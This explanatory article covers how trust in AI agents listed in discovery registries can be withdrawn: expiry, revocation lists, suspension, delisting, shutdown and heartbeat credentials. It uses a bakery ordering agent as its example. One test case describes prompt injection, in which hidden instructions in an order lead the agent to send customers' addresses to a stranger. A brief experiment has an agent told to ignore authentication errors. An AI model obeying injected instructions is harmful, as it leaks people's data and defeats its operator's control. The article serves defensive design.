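# Revocation, expiry and delisting of AI agents in discovery registries

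## What an agent registry lists and what withdrawing trust can mean

An agent discovery registry, or index, is a directory in which people list software agents so that other agents, services and people can find them. It holds a record for each agent, with directions for finding and checking it. *The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI* (Raskar and Gorskikh, 2026) defines an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop. Given a goal, the model chooses an action, calls a tool, looks at the result and continues until it has finished the task. Such agents run on laptops, company servers and rented cloud machines with many different owners. To rebook a flight with an airline's agent, a traveller's agent has to find out where the airline's agent is, who runs it and how to communicate with it. The publisher is the person or organisation that registers an agent and answers for it. A relying party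 is any agent, service or person that decides whether to deal with the agent based on its record and credentials.

Several such directories already exist. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compare five designs, among them the MCP Registry (a central catalogue of servers whose tools agents can call), Microsoft's directory for agents inside companies, and the index of Project NANDA, an open research effort that began at MIT and involves some of the survey's authors. Singh and colleagues want a registry to provide ways to verify that an agent is what it claims to be, check that nobody has tampered with its advertised capabilities, and revoke access after a breach of trust. Revoking access is harder than it looks, because registries let clients keep copies of records for speed, and whoever withdraws a record has to reach those copies too.

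There is no settled standard for agent discovery. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a working group called DAWN on discovery across organisational boundaries. *A Framework for Agent Discovery in DAWN* (Zhang, 2026) proposes an architecture for it. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for overlaps and conflicts among the mechanisms under development there and elsewhere. *The agent URI Scheme and Verifiable Agent Identity* (Ravi, 2026) finds that there is still no interoperable way to identify an agent and verify its claims.

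### Signatures and credentials

The proofs in an agent's record rest on public-key signatures. A signer generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives the public one to anyone who wants it. The signer's software uses the private key and the document to compute a short string of bytes, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A successful check establishes that the document has not changed since it was signed and that the signer had access to the private key, but not who the signer was or whether the document is true.

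A credential is a signed statement about an agent, such as who runs it or what it may do. The party that signs it, called the issuer, can also cancel it. Credentials are similar to the TLS certificate that a browser checks before it opens a secure connection to a website. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025), the paper that sets out NANDA's design, argues that such a certificate "only proves you own a domain" and gives a client no information about an agent's code or behaviour. The paper proposes adding credentials in the World Wide Web Consortium's Verifiable Credentials format, in which auditors and other issuers vouch for particular capabilities.

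### One lookup in NANDA's design

Raskar and colleagues split discovery between a small index that rarely changes and larger documents that publishers can update without touching the index. Their running example is a translation assistant on a Salesforce domain. A client begins with the agent's name and sends it to the index. The index sends back a signed record called an AgentAddr, which contains:

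- the agent's permanent identifier and its readable name;
- the web address of a longer description, the AgentFacts document, on the publisher's own domain;
- optionally, the address of a copy at a third-party host, so that a client can read the description without showing its interest to the publisher;
- optionally, the address of a routing service (an "adaptive resolver") that picks the best server for each request;
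- a cache lifetime, the time for which a client may reuse its copy of the record;
- a signature.

The design limits an AgentAddr record to 120 bytes, but the identifier, name and first web address in the paper's own sample total 130 characters. The format has no field for the agent's status, so a record can lapse or disappear from the index but cannot show that the agent has lost its good standing.

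The client next fetches the AgentFacts document, a file of one to three kilobytes that describes the agent's skills, login methods, audits and certifications. It also lists endpoints, the network addresses where the running agent accepts requests. The client verifies the signatures, picks an endpoint and connects. In Raskar and Gorskikh's version, requests first go to a message box, which checks the sender, filters out bad requests and holds the rest until the agent is ready. The message box protects the agent, but it does not protect clients that contact a bad agent.

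Not every lookup takes all of these steps. In the 2025 design, a client that wants only a connection may skip AgentFacts and go from the AgentAddr straight to the endpoint or to the routing service. In their list of open questions, Raskar and colleagues write that the current logic implies validating AgentFacts first, and ask whether it should. The answer matters for withdrawing trust because the design attaches revocation status to the credentials in AgentFacts, so a client that skips AgentFacts doesn't see it. A lookup can also go through a company's own registry. The index may then hold only a pointer to that registry, with no record of the individual agent to remove.

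The signatures come from different parties. The index resolver, the server that answers the lookup, signs the AgentAddr; Singh and colleagues name the originating registry as the signer. A routing service may sign the temporary tokens it issues. The 2025 paper is inconsistent about who signs AgentFacts. Its table of signed objects lists credential issuers as the signers, and the schema requires an issuer with authority under NANDA's trust framework or a comparable body, but a passage on decentralised updates has the agents sign and upload the documents themselves. Perhaps the agent signs the whole document and the issuers sign particular claims inside it, though Raskar and colleagues do not say so. An outside auditor who signed a claim can cancel it against the publisher's wishes, but if the only signature comes from the agent's own key, only the publisher can withdraw the document.

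According to the same paper, once two agents have completed their first handshake, they don't need the index again until their session expires. A change in the index therefore reaches clients that look the agent up afterwards, but a client already communicating with the agent has no reason to check the index.

### The narrower draft of July 2026

NANDA has since narrowed the purpose of its index. *Federated Resolution for AI Agent Discovery Using AI Catalog and NandaIndex* (Raskar, Sharaf and Chari, 2026), an Internet-Draft dated 19 July, still described a "global switchboard". (An Internet-Draft is a working document for the IETF, valid for at most six months.) A client would present an identity, and the switchboard would direct the client to the discovery system with authority for that identity, which could be another registry. By default, this could take up to eight hops.

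The next day's version, *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors* (Raskar, Sharaf and Chari, 2026), dropped this and covers only agents whose publishers cannot make practical use of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, to announce them. An organisation that can do so might follow the IETF's *DNS-AID* (2026), a draft method for publishing agents in the DNS, or put a catalogue at a standard address on its own website. Clients that know of such a route use it directly, without NandaIndex. The registry is left to serve small businesses with managed websites, individuals whose email address is on a provider's domain, and community projects without a domain. For these publishers, it returns a final object, which is the agent's description, a catalogue that the identity's owner controls or has authorised, or a gateway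 authorised in the same way. It may not refer the client to another registry. The stated reason for the narrower scope is that discovering directories is a separate question with its own operational and governance requirements. The larger idea appears in a preprint from the MIT Media Lab, *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic Web*, which the draft cites as background outside its scope.

Under the new scope, removing an agent from NandaIndex doesn't stop clients from finding it through its own domain. The draft also doesn't define any exchange of records between registries, so a registry has no specified way to pass a removal on to others. The record can now include two optional fields, an expiry time and an address where a client can check for revocation.

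In one of the draft's examples, a single listing involves several parties. Moon Bakery owns a domain but lacks the means to publish agents through it. A hosting company serves the description of the bakery's ordering agent, a cloud provider runs the program, and a registry holds the record that links the description to the bakery. Each of these parties can stop something that the others cannot. Raskar and colleagues forbid clients to assume that whoever hosts a description also owns the identity.

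### Five acts that people call "revoking" an agent

Expiry ends the validity of a credential or record at a time the signer set when signing it. It needs no further action and works even if the issuer has vanished, but it cannot happen before the set time.

An issuer revokes a credential by declaring it invalid before it expires. In NANDA's 2025 design, issuers publish revocation lists, which clients query while interacting with an agent. A client that never checks the list will keep accepting the revoked credential.

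Suspension is a reversible revocation that lasts while someone examines a case. The July 2026 draft lists suspension among the operations for which a registry must authenticate the registrant, but it does not define suspension, limit its duration or give a procedure for lifting it.

Delisting removes an agent's record from a registry, or marks it as deleted, so that new lookups no longer return it. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a command that deregisters a manually added agent by deleting its record. Deleting the record does not revoke the agent's credentials, which will still pass verification when the agent presents them to anyone it contacts directly.

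Shutdown means that the machine's operator stops the program. According to the conference's write-up of Raskar and Gorskikh's talk, listing an agent does not keep it running. Delisting an agent therefore does not stop it.

| Act | Who performs it | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody at the time; the signer set the date in advance | Acceptance by relying parties that check the date | The program, and sessions in which nobody checks the date again |
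| Revocation | The issuer of the credential | Acceptance by relying parties that check its status | The program, its listing, and its credentials from other issuers |
| Suspension | The issuer, who can also lift it | The same as revocation, for a time | The same as revocation |
| Delisting | The registry's operator, possibly at the publisher's request | New lookups in that registry | The program, its credentials, copies of the record elsewhere, and clients that already have the address |
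| Shutdown | The operator of the machine | Everything the program does on that machine | The listing, the credentials, copies of the program on other machines, and anyone else who holds the keys |

### Three test cases

How much each of these acts achieves depends on what has gone wrong, as three variations on the bakery's ordering agent show. In all three, every document is in date and the client checks every signature.

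In the first case, the agent misbehaves but its keys are safe. It takes payment for cakes that the bakery cannot deliver, because of a fault in the model, careless instructions or the owner's dishonesty. The registry's record, the proof on the bakery's website and the signature on the agent's description all verify correctly, because the agent really is the bakery's. A signed audit does not help much either. The sample AgentFacts document in the 2025 paper lists a performance score of 4.8 and an audit on 1 April 2025, and the signature over those values stays valid even if the agent misbehaves the next day.

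The second case is a hijacked agent, one that an attacker steers. For example, a customer hides instructions in the text of an order, the model treats them as commands (a technique called prompt injection), and the agent starts sending other customers' addresses to a stranger. The attacker has not stolen the agent's key, and the program, machine and key are still the ones the bakery registered. If the agent signs its messages, it signs the harmful ones with its genuine key. Raskar and colleagues warn about prompt injection in the July 2026 draft and tell clients to treat the text of catalogue entries as untrusted data. That advice protects a client while it reads a record, but it does not help a client detect that an agent it deals with has already been hijacked.

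In the third case, an impostor steals the private key that the bakery uses to sign its agent's description, then signs a new description that sends orders and payments to the impostor's own server. The signature verifies because the computation gives the same result whoever holds the key. The draft discusses a related fraud, in which an attacker publishes a validly signed entry without any authority over the identity it names. Clients can detect that fraud by checking the evidence that ties the identity to the entry. The same check detects the impostor's new description if the evidence includes a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the description's exact text, but not if the evidence names only the bakery's public key. Even a digest doesn't help if the impostor leaves the description unchanged and simply signs messages in the bakery's name.

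The remedies differ between these cases. Shutting down the bakery's program ends the harm in the first two, if the cloud provider or the bakery is willing, but it doesn't stop the impostor, whose program runs on another machine. Revoking the credential that vouches for the stolen key works against the impostor wherever relying parties check for revocation, but it also cuts off the honest agent until the bakery has a new key. For the hijacked agent, suspension seems better than revocation, since the bakery is itself a victim and will probably want its agent back once it has removed the malicious order. A dishonest bakery will not revoke anything it signed itself, so the decision falls to an outside issuer, the registry or the cloud provider, and none of them can detect the fraud from a signature.

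## Expiring credentials and records

An issuer whose credentials expire after a few minutes has to keep signing new ones. It can withdraw trust in an agent by not renewing its credential, without having to notify anyone. A relying party can tell that the credential has expired using only the credential itself and a clock.

Suppose that each credential lasts for a time L and that the agent fetches a new one just as the old one runs out. If the issuer decides to stop immediately after signing, the agent can use that last credential for the whole of L. A relying party whose clock is slow by an amount ε will accept it for ε longer. The limit is therefore

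longest use after the decision = L + ε

If the decision falls at a random moment, the current credential, with lifetime L, is equally likely to be any age between zero and L, so it has L/2 left on average. A five-minute credential has two and a half minutes left on average and five at worst, with the clock error added to both figures.

Careful operators renew early, and *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* (Wilson, 2024) describes renewing a web certificate after two thirds of its lifetime as a semi-common practice. An agent that does the same always holds a credential with between L/3 and L left. The average time left after a decision made at a random moment then rises from L/2 to 2L/3, which is from 150 to 200 seconds for the five-minute credential. The maximum stays the same.

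The harm an agent can do before its credential expires depends on how fast it sends requests. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, multiplies the request rate by the time available. In sixty seconds, a person who sends one request a second can make 60 unauthorised requests, and an agent that sends 100 a second can make 6,000. Parakhin's simulation of expiring credentials produced exactly 6,000 in all ten runs, which confirms the arithmetic but adds no evidence about real agents. Parakhin would rather limit the number of operations than the time.

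### What constant renewal costs

If N agents each renew their credential once per lifetime of L seconds, the issuers must sign N/L credentials a second. One billion agents with five-minute credentials require 1,000,000,000 / 300, or about 3.3 million, signatures a second. Renewing at two thirds of the lifetime raises the rate to 5 million a second. The table ignores early renewal and clock error.

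| Lifetime | Average use after the decision | Issuances per second for a billion agents | Calls before expiry, at worst, by an agent making 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 days | 23.5 days | 246 | 406 million |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 1,736 | 57.6 million |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 278,000 | 360,000 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 3.3 million | 30,000 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 16.7 million | 6,000 |

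Signing is a small part of the work of renewing credentials. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, measured about 0.05 milliseconds to generate one short signed message on an Apple M2 workstation. At that speed, about 170 processor cores could sign 3.3 million messages a second. The issuer also has to receive each request, authenticate the agent, check whether it still qualifies for a credential and reply before the old credential expires. If each reply were a whole AgentFacts document of one to three kilobytes, the replies alone would total between 3 and 10 gigabytes a second. An issuer could save work by skipping the check, but it would then renew every agent's credential, and expiry would no longer remove the agents that should lose theirs.

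A hash chain can replace most of the signatures. Its owner takes a secret value, applies a one-way function to it many times, publishes the final result and then reveals the earlier values one by one in reverse order. Anyone can apply the function to a newly revealed value and check that the result matches the previously revealed one, but nobody else can compute the next value. In *SpexPay* (2026), a pay-as-you-go system for radio spectrum, a device sends such values to account for its use, which avoids the burden of verifying a signature every five minutes or so. If value 5 arrives after value 2, the receiver applies the function three times, which also verifies the missing values 3 and 4. To be able to withdraw trust by ceasing to release values, the issuer would have to hold the chain and release one value per period, because an agent that held its own chain could carry on without the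 issuer's consent.

Frequent renewal also makes honest agents dependent on the issuer. Suppose agents renew five-minute credentials at two thirds of their lifetime, and the issuer breaks down. Each agent then has between 100 and 300 seconds before its credential expires. After five minutes none has a valid credential, and a relying party cannot tell the breakdown from a deliberate withdrawal. An attacker who can overload the issuer can therefore disable every agent that depends on it. When the issuer recovers, all of them will request new credentials at once. Websites that renew 160-hour certificates at the same point in the lifetime would have more than two days for the issuer to be repaired.

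### Short-lived certificates on the web

The maximum lifetime of web certificates has been falling for years. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and makers of browsers and other software, sets the limit. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cut it from 398 days to 47 in steps. The limit is 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029, according to the certificate issuer DigiCert. Twenty-five issuers voted for the ballot, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Five issuers abstained, and nobody voted against it. Wilson, who proposed the ballot, chose 47 days over 45 so that issuers could sell 45-day certificates without running right up to the limit, and customers could renew them on day 30.

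The ballot argues for shorter lifetimes partly because status checks are unreliable. Several parties have to act before a revocation takes effect, and the queries can be slow or time out, whereas the ballot calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable". Its other main argument is that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue, and domains change hands. It therefore cuts the time an issuer may reuse an earlier check of domain control from 398 days to 10. Renewing a web certificate thus involves a recent check of domain control as well as a new signature, but a fraudulent shop can pass that check as easily as an honest one.

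The Taiwanese issuer TWCA was one of those that abstained. In its voting statement, quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, TWCA called the step from 100 days to 47 "too drastic" and warned that websites that fail to automate renewal might give up encryption altogether. The equivalent for agents would be a relying party that stops checking expiry dates after too many outages.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, now offers certificates that last 160 hours, partly because revocation is unreliable (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). If a website's private key leaks, many relying parties remain exposed until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days. The short certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because not every customer has automated renewal. It is, however, cutting the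 default lifetime from 90 days to 45. The 160-hour lifetime is compulsory for certificates that name a numerical internet address instead of a domain, because such addresses are more transient. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that moves between servers.

Let's Encrypt also planned a trial with a small set of customers to make sure that its own systems would scale, according to *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* by ISRG, the organisation that runs it. Google Trust Services also issues certificates that last a few days, and it lets the customer choose how many days, according to Helme's *Blink and you'll miss them 6 day certificates are here*.

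This is good evidence that automatic renewal works when credentials last days, but much weaker evidence that it works when they last minutes, since 160 hours is 1,920 times as long as five minutes. The closest experience is with the identities that companies issue to their own programs. SPIFFE is a standard for these workload identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. Deochake puts their typical lifetime at one hour and describes revocation as passive, meaning that a certificate works until it expires. One agent registry, the AGNTCY directory, already uses SPIFFE identities. In its "secure mode", which Singh and colleagues describe, directory servers authenticate one another with short-lived ones. If the operators expel a server, its identity soon expires, but the agents it listed keep their identities.

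### The lifetimes in NANDA's design

Once a credential has expired, no relying party should accept it, and only the issuer can supply a new one. When a cached document's lifetime ends, the client only has to fetch the document again, and it may not have changed. Raskar and colleagues (2025) give values for both lifetimes.

| Item | What the time limits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Validity | Under 5 minutes |
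| Certification in the sample AgentFacts | Validity | 1 year |
| Sample index record | Reuse of a copy | 3,600 seconds |
| Sample index record with only a routing service | Reuse of a copy | 300 seconds |
| Static endpoints | Reuse of an address | 1–6 hours |
| Rotating endpoints | Reuse of an address | 5–15 minutes |
| Adaptive routing tokens | Reuse of a routing decision | 30–60 seconds |

According to the paper's introduction, credentials that last under five minutes "allow sub-second revocation". Expiry alone cannot be that fast, since a five-minute credential has an average of two and a half minutes left when it needs to be revoked. Sub-second revocation would have to come from the status lists that the design also includes.

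The certification in the sample document runs from 15 March 2025 to 15 March 2026, about 105,000 times as long as the five-minute figure. Salesforce is both its issuer and the agent's provider. If Salesforce withdrew the certification only by letting it expire, relying parties could keep accepting it for up to a year.

Raskar and colleagues advise clients to expire their caches sooner than the weakest credential. An index record cached for an hour, or an endpoint cached for six, doesn't follow that advice if the credential lasts five minutes. The mismatch is harmless if the client checks the credential's expiry time whenever it connects. A client that goes straight from the index record to the endpoint has no credential to check, so only the cache lifetime limits how long it uses cached data.

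Clients may use a record beyond even that limit. The sample index record contains a duration, 3,600 seconds, but no date of issue. The design lets clients pass signed records to one another, and a client that receives one this way cannot tell when the hour began, so it may start a new hour of its own. Elsewhere the paper says that all signed objects contain an expiry field, which would solve the problem, but neither sample record has one. The optional expiry time in the July 2026 draft would solve the problem for publishers who use it.

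Raskar and colleagues leave open who should set cache lifetimes, and name agents, registries, credential authorities and outside policy engines as candidates. They also ask whether a lifetime should depend on the type of agent or end with a task. Who decides matters because interests differ. Publishers benefit from long lifetimes, which keep their agents reachable when the index is down, and dishonest publishers benefit even more. Customers would benefit from quick withdrawal, but they aren't among the candidates. The safest of these arrangements seems to be a maximum set by the registry, with publishers free to choose anything shorter.

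### Heartbeats in place of individual renewals

Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, proposes a way to get a much shorter window without renewing every credential separately. The motivating example is a coding assistant that hands parts of a job to 50 sub-agents, each with an access token that lasts an hour. The assistant starts to write insecure code and its operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents go on changing the code until their tokens expire. Deochake's protocol makes a sub-agent's credential depend on a regular sign of life, or heartbeat, from the parent agent that created it:

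1. The parent derives a key for each sub-agent and issues it a credential. The credential contains a hash that ties the sub-agent's identifier to the public key with which others can verify the parent's heartbeats. Relying parties store that public key in advance.
2. At a fixed interval Δh, the parent signs a hash of the current period's number and its own public key. This heartbeat takes up 168 bytes, and every sub-agent gets the same one.
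3. When a sub-agent contacts a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures and the hash in the credential. By its own clock, it also checks that the heartbeat is no older than a limit, Wmax.

If the parent stops, its last heartbeat gets too old everywhere, and every service refuses the sub-agents without having to contact anyone. The time until then is at most

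Wmax + Δh + ε

The middle term is needed because the protocol counts time in whole periods. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a 30-second limit, which gives a total of 40 seconds plus the clock error.

*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017) describes an earlier, similar scheme. Each device needs the current heartbeat to obtain the next, so a device that is offline for a single period can never rejoin. But Deochake's settings allow a sub-agent to miss three heartbeats in a row.

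Sharing the heartbeat greatly reduces the signing load. A billion agents in groups of 1,000 would have a million parents, which would together sign 100,000 heartbeats a second, each parent on its own machine. Delivery would still be a burden, because sending 168 bytes to a billion agents every 10 seconds takes about 17 gigabytes a second.

In Deochake's tests, sub-agents lost access after 39.2 seconds where the formula allows 40, and after 7.8 seconds where it allows 8. In a three-level hierarchy, the lowest agent kept access for 8.16 seconds against a limit of 8, which Deochake counts as a pass. In another experiment, Deochake killed the parent of five workers running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. With hour-long tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake observed. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. A worker instructed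 to ignore authentication errors kept trying, and all ten attempts failed. In a four-level group of 49 agents, the 48 below the root lost access within 16 seconds.

These tests ran on one workstation and in a sandbox, and Deochake lists operation across several regions as untested. The paper's headline 90-fold improvement is based on comparing 40 seconds with a token's one-hour lifetime. Against the five-minute credentials in NANDA's design, the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

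Because the window is short, services refuse some honest agents when heartbeats are lost. In a simulation with 100 sub-agents, services refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts when 10% of heartbeats were lost, and 1.24% when 30% were lost. If delivery stops altogether, the whole group freezes after 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for mission-critical work. The parent can hand out heartbeats for future periods in advance, but this lengthens the window because sub-agents can use them after the parent has stopped. A service whose clock is 30 seconds slow accepts sub-agents for up to 70 seconds, and one whose clock is 30 seconds fast may refuse honest agents immediately.

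For a registry, the larger difficulty is cutting off one agent among many. If an issuer sent a single heartbeat for all the agents it vouches for, stopping it would disable all of them. Deochake proposes cutting off a single sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. But the heartbeat contains nothing specific to one sub-agent, and each sub-agent presents the parent's signature whenever it authenticates, so the excluded one can keep authenticating with a current heartbeat that it gets from a sibling or copies from the sibling's traffic. Heartbeats therefore suit an operator who wants to stop a whole group of its own agents. An issuer that wants to stop one agent and spare the others needs individual renewals or a status list.

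### Expiry and the bakery's agent

Expiry is most useful when nobody remembers to revoke an agent's access. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, a column written from the viewpoint of a compliance-software vendor, describes companies that delete an agent from a dashboard but leave its access in place. The column recommends short-lived credentials for single actions, "so there's nothing left to collect". If a bakery closes and its agent stops renewing its credentials, they lapse without anyone having to revoke them, unless another program that shares them keeps renewing them. The column identifies shared tokens as the ones that cause trouble when an agent is retired.

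The hijacked agent keeps requesting renewals, and it passes every check that an automatic issuer is likely to make because its key, machine and domain are still the bakery's. If a customer complains only after three days, an issuer of five-minute credentials will have renewed the agent's credential 864 times. The five-minute expiry limits further misuse only once somebody tells the issuer about the hijack. Deochake notes that heartbeats likewise do not detect misbehaviour, so the total exposure is the time to detection plus the heartbeat window.

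Limiting the number of renewals helps somewhat. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends issuing each credential for a single task, with a maximum number of renewals and no way to widen its permissions. In its example of the waste from longer tokens, 100 agents each run a two-minute task 1,000 times a day using fifteen-minute tokens. The tokens outlast the tasks by a total of 21,666 agent-hours a day, during which a stolen token would still work. With five-minute credentials and a limit of 11 renewals, the hijacked agent would lose access after an hour even if nobody had noticed the hijacking. This suits tasks that end, but the bakery takes orders all day, so somebody would have to approve the agent again every hour. If the bakery automated the approval, the hijacker would get it too.

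When an agent that rewrites itself asks for renewal, the issuer has to decide whether this is still the program it approved. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If the issuer treats each as a continuation of the original, together they can spend 200. The paper proposes a central ledger that retires the old version and divides its remaining allowance in a single step. Services must check every protected action against this ledger. This prevents the doubling but gives up the main convenience of expiry, because a service that cannot reach the ledger has to refuse the action.

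A dishonest bakery that signs its own credentials will keep renewing them. An outside auditor could stop renewing them, but no auditor can repeat an audit every five minutes. A fresh signature would mean only that the auditor had not changed its mind since its last inspection. To change its mind between inspections, it would need another source of information.

Whether expiry stops the impostor with the stolen key depends on what the issuer requires at renewal. If the key alone is enough, the impostor can renew as easily as the bakery. If the issuer also requires proof of control over the bakery's domain, the impostor cannot renew, and a short lifetime ends the fraud soon after the bakery changes to a new key. The bakery has to change keys because the impostor could also use any credential renewed for the old one.

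## Revocation lists and status checks

An issuer cannot alter copies of a credential already in circulation, and their signatures will continue to verify. To withdraw the credential before it expires, the issuer must publish a second signed document recording the withdrawal, which relying parties then have to consult. Web certificates have long worked this way, and two proposed agent directories, NANDA and the Agent Name Service, reuse existing web methods.

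### Lists of revoked certificates

The first method was the certificate revocation list (CRL). The issuer signs a list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked and publishes it at a fixed web address. A client downloads the list, verifies the signature and rejects any certificate whose serial number is on the list.

A certificate's entry in the revocation list is the only record that it was revoked. According to APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), the issuer doesn't change the certificate itself, so in theory it could restore the certificate by deleting the entry. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, calls this "a truly terrible idea". An issuer that wants to reinstate trust has to issue a new certificate.

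A CRL grows with every revocation. Its drawback, according to *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016), is that a client must download the whole list to check one certificate. Certificates usually come in chains, in which one issuer vouches for the next, and checking a chain of n certificates takes n downloads. According to *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025), the web had more than 900 million valid certificates and more than 8 million revoked ones in November 2024. Even at 16 bytes per serial number, one list of all the revoked certificates would be 128 megabytes.

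### Asking about one certificate

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a query. The client sends the certificate's serial number to the issuer's server, which returns a short signed answer: good, revoked or unknown. The answer stays short however many certificates the issuer has revoked, but the client has to wait for it and the issuer has to keep answering queries. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt received about 340 billion queries a month at its peak in 2025, or more than 140,000 a second. Akamai donated the use of its content delivery network, a worldwide set of servers that keep copies close to users, but about 15,000 queries a second still went to Let's Encrypt's own servers.

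With stapling, a website fetches the signed revocation status of its certificate and sends it along with the certificate, so visitors don't have to request it themselves. An impostor using a revoked certificate will leave the status out, so stapling stops the impostor only if the client requires it.

### The W3C's list of bits

NANDA's 2025 design relies on a newer kind of list, which *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) defines for Verifiable Credentials. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted it as a Recommendation, its grade for finished standards, on 15 May 2025. The issuer keeps a row of bits, one for each credential, and revokes a credential by changing its bit from zero to one. In *Token Status List (TSL)*, Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026) propose a similar design at the IETF for several other signed token formats.

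Suppose that an auditor issues a credential to the bakery's ordering agent and gives it position 94,567, the number in one of the Recommendation's examples. The check then works as follows:

1. The auditor writes three things into the credential before signing it: the position, the web address of the list and the purpose of the entry, which is revocation.
2. A client that receives the credential fetches the list from that address. The list is itself a signed credential, so the client verifies its signature.
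3. The client makes sure that the list has the same purpose as the entry in the credential.
4. It decompresses the list and rejects it if it has fewer than 131,072 entries.
5. It reads the bit at position 94,567. Zero means that the credential is still valid, and one means that the auditor has revoked it.

Computers store bits in groups of eight, called bytes. Since 94,567 = 8 × 11,820 + 7, the bakery's bit is the last one in byte 11,820, counting both bits and bytes from zero. A programmer who reads each byte from the wrong end gets the bit for credential 94,560 instead. Longley and colleagues warn that such mistakes can make a revoked credential look valid.

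The minimum of 131,072 entries takes up 131,072 / 8 = 16,384 bytes, or 16 KB, before compression. Most of the bits are zero, and GZIP compresses long runs of identical bits very well. In an illustration in the Recommendation, a 16 KB list with a couple of revocations shrinks to 135 bytes. Longley and colleagues claim that a list for 100,000 credentials stays below "a few hundred bytes" when the issuer has revoked a few hundred of them. That seems optimistic, because they also advise issuers to assign positions at random. For 300 revocations at random positions, no lossless compression can average less than about 370 bytes, and GZIP will need more, though the list will still be much smaller than a CRL.

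A credential can also have an entry on a second list for suspensions. The auditor could set the bakery's suspension bit while the bakery cleans up a hijacked agent, then clear the bit afterwards. Longley and colleagues define suspension as reversible and revocation as final, but the bits work the same way on both lists. A client that reads a zero today cannot tell whether the bit was a one yesterday unless the client kept the older list or the issuer offers past versions.

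The status list may also come from a different issuer than the credential. Longley and colleagues allow this because there can be legal, institutional or political reasons to separate the power to issue credentials from the power to revoke them. A registry could guard against a dishonest bakery by accepting credentials the bakery signs for itself only if someone else issues their status list.

### How old a status list can get

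The issuer can include a field named ttl in the list, which gives the number of milliseconds after which a client should fetch a new copy. If the issuer leaves it out, "no default value is assumed". The issuer can also set an end date, after which the list is no longer valid. Longley and colleagues do not recommend a minimum or maximum validity period, and their sample list has no ttl and no end date. A client could keep using such a list for years without breaking any rule about expiry.

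The holder of a credential may supply the status list to the client, as a website does with a stapled OCSP response. A revoked agent could therefore present the last list on which its bit was still zero, and the signature would be valid. An expiry date on the list limits how long the agent can do this, and a client that always fetches its own copy avoids the problem.

Caches add to the delay even when everybody is honest. A content delivery network may keep its copy of the list for a time C, and the client may then keep the copy it receives for a time T. If the client starts counting when the copy arrives, then

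longest acceptance after the issuer changes the bit = C + T

With five minutes for each, a client could accept a revoked agent for ten minutes.

One signature on a revocation list covers many credentials. An issuer could sign a new list every five minutes and have each one expire after five minutes, which would limit the use of a revoked credential about as tightly as five-minute credentials do. A billion agents fit on 7,630 lists of the minimum size, so this takes about 25 signatures a second, compared with 3.3 million a second to renew each credential individually. Relying parties do more work, however, because they have to keep fetching the lists.

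### When the status server doesn't answer

A client that gets no answer to a status check can accept the credential anyway (soft fail) or refuse it (hard fail). The W3C algorithm ends in an error if the client cannot fetch the list, and the client must decide how to respond.

Hotel Wi-Fi shows why browsers chose soft fail, which means accepting a certificate when its status can't be checked. A guest's laptop often has no internet access until the guest logs in, so the browser can't reach the server that would confirm the status of the login page's certificate. A browser that required an answer would never open the page. *TLS hardening* (2014), written after the Heartbleed bug had exposed private keys on many web servers, describes browsers that allow the connection when the check fails, and others that never check at all. An attacker who has stolen a website's key and controls the Wi-Fi network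 can therefore block the status query, and the browser will accept the revoked certificate.

Soft fail may work somewhat better for agents than for websites. An attacker who impersonates a website with a stolen key usually has to sit between the browser and the site, where blocking a status query is easy. The customer who hijacks the bakery's agent with a malicious order isn't in that position, and neither is a dishonest bakery, so their victims' queries would normally get through. Either attacker could still flood the status server with traffic, and clients that soft-fail would then accept every revoked agent that depends on that server.

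Under hard fail, the same flood would shut out every honest agent on the list. Ordinary outages also block honest agents. If a client needs fresh answers from five issuers whose servers each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, at least one server is down 0.5% of the time. The client would then refuse an honest agent for about 44 hours a year.

Most of that problem goes away if the client keeps the last list it received and refuses only when the list is older than some limit. With a limit of one hour, outages shorter than an hour rarely matter, and an attacker who blocks the server gains at most an hour before the client starts refusing. The limit could depend on what is at stake. A client might accept an hour-old list when it asks the bakery for opening times, but require a new one before it pays for a wedding cake.

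### What a status check reveals

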